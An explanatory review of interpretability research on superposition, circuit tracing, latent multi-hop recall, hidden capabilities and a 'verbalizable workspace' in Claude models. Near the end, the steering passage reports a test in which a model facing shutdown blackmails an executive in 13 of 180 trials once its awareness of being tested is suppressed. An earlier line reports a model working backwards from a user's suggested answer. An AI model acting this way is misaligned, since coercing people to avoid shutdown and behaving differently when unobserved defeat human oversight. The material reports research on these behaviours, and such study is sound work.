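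Storing a million conjunctions takes about 20 dimensions and computing them takes about 4,500, if we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2. But the constants matter a lot at this size. Random directions need about 900 dimensions to keep every overlap among a million features below 1/4, which is enough for a threshold to read any two active features. For computation, a single layer with 16-bit weights can hold the required 18.5 million bits at a width of about 1,100, so the two requirements are close at a million features. For a trillion conjunctions, the same calculations with constants included give about 1,800 dimensions for storage and at least 1.5 million for computation.

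The bound has the same order of growth if the network is allowed to fail on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is below half. It also applies to rearranging stored features into an arbitrary new order, a task that involves no logic.

Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any member of a family of tasks, not to a single specialised function. For example, a network that only combines neighbouring features in a list, the first with the second and so on, follows a rule that may take few bits to specify. This is also why the random layer of Hänni and colleagues does not contradict the bound. For 500 billion conjunctions the bound is about 4.4 million neurons, again ignoring constants, but the example above used only 100,000. The layer always has the same task, to make every pair readable, so random weights are good enough, and the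 readout contains the information about which pair to read.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to their bound. Its width is of order √d' log d', or about 20,000 for a million conjunctions, ignoring constant factors. The network gives each conjunction its own random set of neurons and connects both of its input features to that set, again with a bias of −1. In Hänni and colleagues' layer, each input instead has a random set of neurons that it reuses for all its conjunctions. Giving each conjunction its own set works well when each input appears in few conjunctions. Adler and Shavit use other methods for inputs that appear in more than d'^(1/4) conjunctions, which is about 32 when d' is a million.

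The finished network makes no errors when at most two features are active, and its output can feed directly into another such network. But allowing k active features multiplies the width by a factor of order k2ᵏ log d, which is more than 10,000 for ten active features, so the construction is a poor guide to layers where many features are active at once.

### Do trained networks share neurons this way?

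These constructions show what weights could do, but training might not find such weights. Shi and colleagues describe an encouraging case in which researchers trained two-layer networks on sparse conjunctions and found signs that different outputs used separate sets of neurons. A dispute over another test case took three papers to resolve.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for splitting weights into meaningful parts on a small network. The network had 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. For each input x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual stream of 1,000 dimensions carried the inputs along fixed random directions, so the x term reached the output directly. That left 100 ReLUs for the network's 50 neurons to compute.

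A simple strategy is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50 inputs. The trained network had a lower error than this strategy, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03 on average, so each input also leaks slightly into the other outputs. The neurons can reduce the total error by correcting these leaks. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training the neurons alone to output

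ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is now the list of all inputs and the matrix M describes the mixing between them.

They then varied M. Without mixing, ignoring half the inputs gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active input, and the trained networks did no better when inputs were sparse. When they continued training a mixing-trained network without mixing, its error immediately returned to this level. So mixing did not just help training find a solution that also works without it. With random mixing, the error fell as the typical size of M's entries grew to about 0.03, and rose for larger entries.

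The evidence that mixing caused the advantage is strong, although Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs. How the network uses the mixing is less clear. Bhagat and colleagues built a set of weights from M alone, which performed better than the simple strategy but worse than the trained network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the usual square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half its outputs and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.75 on every output. The first has the lower average squared error (0.50 against 0.56), but the second has the lower average fourth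 power (0.32 against 0.50).

In their experiment, each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time. With squared error as the loss, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the others. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across inputs fell from 100% of its mean to 3%. Every other exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8 gave a similar result.

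The trained weights resemble the random subsets used by Hänni and colleagues. Each input strongly activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. To check that each input's set of neurons identifies it, the researchers moved the activations caused by one input onto another input's neurons. For every pair with sets of equal size, the largest output then corresponded to the second input.

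A simplified network built from only the list of connections and three numbers (one weight for connected neurons, one for all others, and a scale for the output) had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. Ignoring half the inputs gave a loss 28 times as high, but the loss is the fourth power of the error, so the typical error was about 2.3 times as large. Artificial sets of five neurons per input did about as well as the learned ones (1.12 times the trained loss), provided that the sets overlapped little and used all neurons equally. The exact choice of neurons therefore seems unimportant.

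Sharing causes a systematic error in the network's outputs. When one input is active, the corresponding output is only about 81% of the correct value. Lowering all outputs also reduces the unwanted values in the many outputs that should be zero, which the fourth-power loss penalizes heavily.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition in a small network. It supports the larger constructions less strongly, because the network has a single layer and computes a separate ReLU of each input, with no conjunctions or error correction. The researchers also trained a version ten times as large, which spread its errors almost as evenly, but they did not check whether it used the same code. The result also depends on the loss. Squared error was enough to make features share dimensions in the storage experiments of Elhage and colleagues, but here it made the network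 drop half the functions. Language models train on neither of these losses, so we cannot infer from this experiment how much they compute this way.

### Conjunctions in a random layer

A layer can make conjunctions readable without training. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough ReLU layer with random, normally distributed input weights and no bias makes every conjunction of two features readable when inputs are sparse. The required width is proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the allowed readout error.

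The readout for features A and B divides the neurons into two groups. In one group, the neuron's weights for A and B have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs. The readout subtracts the average output of the second group from that of the first. With weights of standard deviation 1 and no other active features, the averages are:

| Active features | Same signs | Opposite signs | Difference |
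|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only, or B only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only A is active, the sign of the weight for B has no effect, so neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign have the same average output as neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and those with opposite signs partly cancel. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the two groups' averages differ. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, random variation in this difference is about 0.04 to 0.05, much less than the signal of 0.47. Other active features weaken the signal roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so handling more of them requires a wider layer.

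Researchers often test for a feature in a language model by fitting a linear readout, called a probe, to its activations. Hänni and colleagues suggest that random mixing could explain the puzzling finding that probes on language models could detect "exactly one is true" for arbitrary pairs of concepts. If the activations contain the two concepts and their conjunction, a weighted sum of the three can produce "exactly one". A successful probe for "in French and about dogs" could therefore be detecting a by-product of the layer's nonlinearity that no later layer uses.

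## Multi-step behaviour in trained language models

Questions that need two steps of recall are a good test of whether later layers use a feature, because the answer depends on something the question does not mention. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Both routes give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

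### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because the model's neurons are polysemantic, they replaced its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of each MLP instead of reconstructing activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The Haiku version had 30 million features.

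Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to turn this replacement into a graph of the model's computation on a single prompt:

1. Run the prompt and record which transcoder features are active, usually about a hundred per token.
2. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP. The replacement then gives exactly the same final scores as the model.
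3. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values for this prompt. Do the same for the rescaling factors. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
4. Draw an arrow for each contribution. Its size is the activation of the source multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target.
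5. Remove the features and arrows with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.

A graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows after this, so Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings by hand. Their "Texas" group contained several features for different contexts, as they found no single feature for Texas. One of these features responds to text about the state's law and government.

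In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" group, and the word "capital" activates a group of features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the two groups raise the score of "Austin", much as a conjunction feature responds to two inputs. The graph also links "Dallas" directly to features that promote "Austin", so the memorised shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

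The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from Haiku. The researchers therefore tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the most likely answers were two other state capitals, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

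In a more specific test, they kept Dallas in the prompt but suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for another place, found using a similar prompt about a city there. Without this intervention, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%.

| Features in place of "Texas" | Strength of activation | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
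| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

If Haiku had relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin, these substitutions should not have produced the matching capitals. The results for California and Georgia are the most convincing, because the other three needed much stronger activation, which may push the model outside its normal range. Changes in the answer are also better evidence than changes in other features. The editing technique holds features at their edited values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement between features and graph.

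Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and caution that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

The transcoder is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested one without error terms on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but without high confidence. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases.

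The Dallas result does not seem to be unique to Claude. According to *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of such graphs, researchers have found very similar steps in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### How often models take both steps

A single prompt can show that a model is able to take two steps internally, but measuring how often it does so requires many prompts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, a model family from 2023, on 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete it in two steps, a model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother.

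To test whether the models identified the singer, the researchers took the vector at the end of the song title and applied each model's final scoring weights to it. They checked whether "Stevie" scored higher than it did when the prompt named a different song, such as "Thriller". In a second version, they kept the song but changed the relation, for example from "singer" to "plagiarist".

To test whether a model used the singer's identity, the researchers shifted the vector slightly in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie". They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the success rate at the best layer for each test.

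| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the singer (different song) | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Identifies the singer (different relation) | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Uses the singer's identity | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using the result. In the 7B model, both steps succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. If the two successes were unrelated, multiplying their separate rates would give about the same figure (0.71 × 0.64 = 45%). The combined result therefore adds little evidence that the steps work together as a chain.

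The averages combine types of question with very different results. In the 70B model, both steps succeeded on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a named president passed this threshold in every model. Yang and colleagues point out that they tested one route through one layer at a time, so these figures may underestimate how often models take both steps.

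### Combining facts learned separately

Another weakness of tests with real facts is that the training text may contain the answer to the two-step question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these chains.

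For 450 of the chains, the training data also included two-step questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with their answers. This gave the models a chance to learn the general procedure. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for testing.

All four models learned the separate facts and could usually answer the test questions if they first wrote the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the prediction error on the correct answers. It was about the same as on randomly shuffled answers, so these models did not give the right city even a slightly higher probability than a random one.

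The models succeeded without written reasoning when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. This is good evidence that the model combined the facts internally, because no training text could have linked the invented Kevin to Python's creator.

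It remains unclear why two invented facts are so much harder to combine. Balesni and colleagues tried rewarding Llama during training for representing the spouse at layer 10 of 32 whenever it processed a two-step question, but accuracy did not improve. They warn that teaching a trained model a few hundred new facts is very different from its original training, so the result may not apply to facts it learned in the usual way.

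### Depth as a limit on the number of steps

Two-step recall works only if the steps happen in the right order. Suppose a 32-layer model looks up the state of a city, such as Dallas, in layer 10 and the capital of a state in layer 20. "Texas" is then available when layer 20 needs it. If the lookups are reversed, layer 10 has no state to work with, and "Texas" appears only in layer 20, after the layer that could have used it.

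A wider model can carry more features at once and look up more facts in the same layer. But those lookups all read the same incoming vector, so none can use another's result. Extra width can replace a step only if the model stores the combined fact directly, as in the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The storage this requires grows quickly with the number of steps. With 1,000 entities and 20 relations, there are 20,000 single facts, 400,000 two-step combinations and 8 million three-step combinations.

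Balesni and colleagues note that if a model stored each fact once, at a random depth, two facts would be in the right order half the time. By the same reasoning, three facts would be in order one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. Storing extra copies of each fact makes the right order more likely, and the copies take up weights but no room in the activation vector. With two copies of each fact, a two-step question fails only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which happens one time in six.

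If the order of the facts across layers were the only obstacle, the models in the experiment should have answered about half the test questions correctly. To check whether order was an obstacle at all, the researchers trained Llama on the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24. The model still failed the two-step questions, with a prediction error close to chance. The right order is therefore necessary but not sufficient for answering them.

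Some evidence suggests that models complete the first step early enough for later layers to use the result. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied models with 32 to 80 layers by copying vectors into a second prompt that led the model to describe them in words. The models had usually identified the intermediate entity in the early layers. In Yang and colleagues' 7B model, however, the score for the intermediate entity peaked in the last layer, too late to use. The difference may come from the method, because Yang and colleagues computed the score with the model's final scoring weights, which suit vectors from late layers and could miss the same information in earlier ones.

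LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers, was also no better at the second step, using the singer's identity, than LLaMA-2 7B, which has 32. This comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the models also differ in width and in how well they know the facts.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, had more control because they trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four steps. The models could learn to answer without writing out the intermediate steps. The number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. Ordering the training examples by difficulty, known as a curriculum, reduced the data requirement but did not remove it.

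Growth rates measured at only three points are uncertain, though Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why the depth has to grow. The exponential growth in the data needed may be related to the number of possible questions, which multiplies with every added step. If a model has to see a fixed share of these questions before it learns the general procedure, the data it needs will grow at the same rate.

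### Recent models

Large commercial models have improved at this task. In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* reported results on a new set of questions about real facts, which the models had to answer immediately. One question was which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
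|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models are not always better. Questions like the one about Tesla are unlikely to appear in the training text, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers to them than to questions about singers and their mothers.

If every step were equally reliable, Gemini's 60% on two steps would imply about 46% on three, and Opus 4's 31% would imply about 17%. Both models score lower than that on three steps. The extra drop fits the idea that later steps have fewer layers left to run in, but the three-step questions may also depend on more obscure facts. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published how many layers these models have, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their scores is due to depth.

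### What written reasoning changes

A model that writes out its reasoning, a method known as chain of thought, can take more steps than its layers allow in a single pass. It runs through all its layers once for each token it writes, and that token then becomes part of the input. Once the model has written "Texas", the word is available from the first layer, and answering the rest of the question takes only one step of recall. A 32-layer model that writes ten tokens before its answer can apply up to 11 × 32 = 352 layers in sequence.

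A longer prompt does not let the model perform more computations in sequence. Attention in any layer can only use what earlier layers have computed for the other tokens, so the longest possible sequence is still 32 layers. Writing meaningless filler would not lengthen this sequence either, because the filler does not carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

Written reasoning gives a model extra depth but passes little information through each token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, compared with 65,536 for an activation vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers. Written reasoning therefore works best when each intermediate result fits in a few words, such as "Texas" or the name of a spouse. Attention also gives later positions access to the activation vectors of earlier tokens, but a result that first appears in layer 20 is available only to the layers after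 it.

Lindsey and colleagues found a result that passes between tokens without being written out. Haiku was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there raised the probability of ending the line with "habit" from 19% to 95%. The team found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

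The steps a model writes down do not always match its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that in some cases Haiku performed the steps it wrote down. In another case, a user had suggested an answer, and Haiku worked backwards from it, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

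## Why represented information may not show in behaviour

A model usually represents more information than appears in its output. For example, Haiku planned two possible rhymes for a couplet but could end it with only one. Other information does not affect the output because later layers do not use it, or because the prompt does not activate it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each kind of test can establish.

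### What each test can establish

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the feature | Some readout predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| The feature is readable | A stated kind of readout recovers its value to a stated accuracy |
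| The direction is known | A method recovers the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and length |
| A reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in their place |
| The feature causes a behaviour | Changing the feature changes the behaviour through the proposed route |
| An explanation describes the mechanism | It predicts the results of new interventions, inside the model and in its output |

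Evidence for one claim may be only weak evidence for the next. A probe can read a feature perfectly and still be a poor tool for intervention. In the earlier example, "cat" had the direction (1, 0) and "happy" had (0.6, 0.8), and the weights (1, −0.75) read "cat" perfectly. A researcher might mistake these weights for the direction of "cat" and add them to the activation vector. This would raise the reading for "cat" by 1.56 but lower the reading for "happy" by 0.94. Adding the true direction would raise "cat" by 1 and leave "happy" unchanged.

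A failed probe is weak evidence that a feature is missing. For example, when two rare features share one number, a linear probe does poorly on them, but a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly. A successful probe is also weak evidence that the network uses a feature, since probes can work even on random layers and may detect something that no later layer uses. Scores for sparse autoencoders need similar care, since Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values yet scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

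Only an intervention can show that a feature causes a behaviour. An intervention can also reveal an ability that the model does not show when asked.

### An image generator with a hidden ability

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each model received a vector of numbers specifying a circle's colour and size. The training set contained 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, a combination absent from the training images. A separate network judged the colour and size of each generated circle.

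The researchers plotted colour accuracy against size accuracy throughout training, so that each stage became a point in what they call concept space. When the difference in size was more conspicuous than the difference in colour, the model first moved towards drawing small red circles, then turned sharply towards the correct small blue circle. When colour was more conspicuous, it moved towards large blue circles first. In general, the more a property changed the pixels, the sooner the model learned it.

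Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already vary colour and size independently at the turn, even though it still drew the wrong image. They tested this on saved copies of a model that had learned size first, by strengthening "blue" in two ways. One method added the direction for "blue" to the model's internal vector. The other exaggerated the instruction, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

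| Method | Training steps before it worked |
|---|---|
| Adding the "blue" direction | about 6,000 |
| Exaggerating the instruction | about 6,000 |
| Ordinary instruction | about 8,000, or never |

Both interventions began to work at about the same point in all five training runs. With ordinary instructions, some runs never succeeded.

The interventions did not work at earlier stages of training, which suggests that they did not supply the ability themselves. The researchers also took the part of the finished model that converts instructions into internal vectors and put it into earlier copies. Copies from about the point at which the interventions began to work onwards could then follow ordinary instructions wherever the finished model could. In the last 2,000 steps, the model therefore seems to have learned mainly to translate the instruction into a form that the rest of the network could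 already use, which helps to explain the delay.

The delay can be much longer. One model was trained on photographs of celebrities that included no women wearing hats. After 2 million steps, it still drew women without hats when asked for women wearing them, although interventions on its internal vectors produced the right images from about 500,000 steps onward.

Incomplete instructions can also hide an ability. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the word "red" from half of the instructions for red triangles and then asked for blue triangles. The model reached perfect accuracy after about 1,000 steps when given exaggerated instructions, but with ordinary ones it still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

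Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly. This is harder to test in language models than in the image generator, which had only a few known properties, so the researchers knew which one to strengthen. A text prompt can be worded in countless ways, so the failure of one wording does not mean that ordinary prompting fails.

Some results from language models point the same way. In the earlier work on linear maps for relations, edits sometimes succeeded more often than the model answered correctly. Park and colleagues also cite large gains on a set of difficult tasks when language models wrote out their reasoning. These gains are weaker support, because writing out reasoning adds steps of computation and so may extend an ability as well as reveal it.

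### Facts that questions cannot reach

A model can also store a fact in a form that no known intervention lets it use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving their birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained language models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

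The models learned the biographies almost perfectly and could continue them word for word. Whether they could answer questions depended on how the training text presented the facts:

| Text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and orders | 96.6% |

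The problem with single biographies remained even in a model with 682 million parameters that had seen each biography 1,350 times. The only partial success was 33% on birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fitted nearly linear probes at different points in the biographies. In the models trained on one biography per person, a probe placed early in the text identified the employer about 2% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common one. Accuracy jumped to almost 100% at the word just before the employer. These models had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the name lacks those cues. In the models trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the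 text had stated any of them.

In the single-biography models, the weights contain the fact, but the activation vector at the person's name does not seem to carry it. Probes failed to find the fact there, though they could have missed it if it was in a nonlinear form. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights also failed, even though it could have made use of many nonlinear codes. Together, these results are strong evidence that the fact is missing when the model reads the question.

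Giving several varied biographies to only some people, the "celebrities", also helped the models answer questions about everyone else. Mixing questions about half of the people into training from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. How a model encodes a fact therefore depends on what else it is learning at the time.

These are small models trained on artificial text. Well-known facts appear on the internet in many wordings and orders, so the problem probably matters most for facts that occur in only one form in a model's training data.

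### A reportable part of Claude's activations

A model may be able to use a fact represented in its activation vector for some purposes but not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the activations that Anthropic's Claude models can put into words. They did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

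Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a middle layer's vector affects the final vectors at the same token and all later ones. The answer for one prompt is a table of numbers, called a Jacobian. Averaging over token positions and 1,000 varied prompts gives one matrix J for each layer, which reduces the influence of any single context. Multiplying J by the final scoring weights U gives

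word scores ≈ U × J × h

where h is the activation vector, leaving aside some rescaling. Each row of U × J is a direction associated with one token, such as "spider". The method resembles the linear maps for single relations described earlier, but it covers everything the model might say.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so these directions overlap. Because only about 25 of them are typically active at once, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the vectors that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can form with positive weights. In the middle layers, the directions together span most of the residual stream, so the J-space is not a separate block of dimensions. On a typical input, it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

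To test whether the model uses the J-space, the researchers swapped the strengths of two directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

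Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the answer. If the direction for "spider" simply contained part of the direction for "eight", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

The researchers separately tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the representation. They used other prompts to estimate the full direction for each unspoken intermediate concept. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part on 90 questions.

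| Part swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 85–90% | 6% |

The last row gives a good example of testing the proposed route as well as the effect. Changing the remainder altered some answers, but mostly because later layers then wrote the new concept into the J-space.

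### What stays outside the J-space

Information outside the J-space can also affect behaviour. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It must have had another representation of the language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions about the passage.

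When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with a fixed line width, it breaks the lines in roughly the right places, so it must track the number of characters. Yet no numbers appear in the J-space as it does this. Numbers do appear there when the model is asked how long a line is. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement did not change where it broke its lines. Someone who looked only at the J-space during ordinary writing would wrongly conclude that the model was not counting.

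To see what the J-space contributes overall, Gurnee and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already about to produce. The broadest removal brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but had almost no effect on judging the sentiment of a text or answering multiple-choice questions. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps held some of the information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

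Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve it. But with the J-space removed, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test in which the model has to produce the answer itself. Producing a fact often needs the J-space, while recognising it among several options may not.

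### Criticisms of the workspace interpretation

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the comparison with the brain before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues welcomed the result but objected that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. They also noted that the J-space has no dedicated neurons and largely lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

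Gurnee and colleagues answered part of the objection about capacity with an experiment on word lists. With unrelated words, only about six of those read so far appeared in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Many more appeared when the words were all animals, including some the model had not yet read. The figure of 25 is therefore a count of active directions, several of which can describe the same idea.

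Dehaene and colleagues also asked for evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. The researchers then mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. According to the commentary, this is a sign of limited capacity, but it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

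The findings also have limitations that don't depend on the comparison with the brain. The lens only finds concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is an unordered list, so it cannot show how the model solves the binding problem, which is how it keeps track of which concepts belong together. Some readouts make no sense to people. The lens also finds almost nothing in the first third of the network, which could reflect the model itself or a failure of the method.

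The J-space is linked to what the model says partly by definition, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words, so the results on unspoken reasoning are more informative. Anthropic's researchers obtained the main results on their own closed models, but in the commentary Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of them on an open model. Hugging Face's guide to the method, *J-Space*, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

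### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning as tests

Prompting is the simplest way to look for a latent capability, but a failed prompt is weak evidence that the capability is absent. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes work in which trained probes recovered more facts from language models than written prompts did, so the prompts had underestimated the facts stored in the models. It also describes models that gave different answers when researchers reworded a question.

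Steering adds or removes a feature direction while the model runs. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot teach the model anything lasting. Gurnee and colleagues used it on a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and discovers that the executive planning to shut it down that day is having an affair. Without steering, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, and in 71% of them it stated that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space, it mentioned a test in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

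This is good evidence that recognising the test helped prevent blackmail. We can't infer from it how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real situation, because removing these directions may affect more than the model's suspicion. Even with them removed, the model refused in most trials, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

Fine-tuning is a more powerful test, but it changes the weights, so a model that succeeds afterwards may have learned the ability during fine-tuning instead of already having it.

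The experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li show how to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model facts or only taught it to answer questions about facts it had already learned. The fine-tuning questions left out the people in the test, and the facts about each person were random, so the questions gave no information about the test answers. A model that correctly named these people's employers must have learned them from the biographies, and fine-tuning had only taught it how to answer. Models that had seen only one biography of each person answered almost perfectly about the people in the fine-tuning questions but got almost nothing right about the others. If the test had covered only the first group, the answers these models memorised during fine-tuning would have been mistaken for an ability they already had.

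Testing on new examples works less well for skills. If a model learns to add during fine-tuning, it will also succeed on sums it has never seen, so testing it on new sums doesn't reveal whether it could add before. A better test is to apply the same fine-tuning to an earlier copy of the model, or to one whose training lacked the relevant material. If that model needs far more examples to reach the same accuracy, the original probably had much of the ability already. It might still have lacked the complete skill and only had features that made the skill easier to learn.

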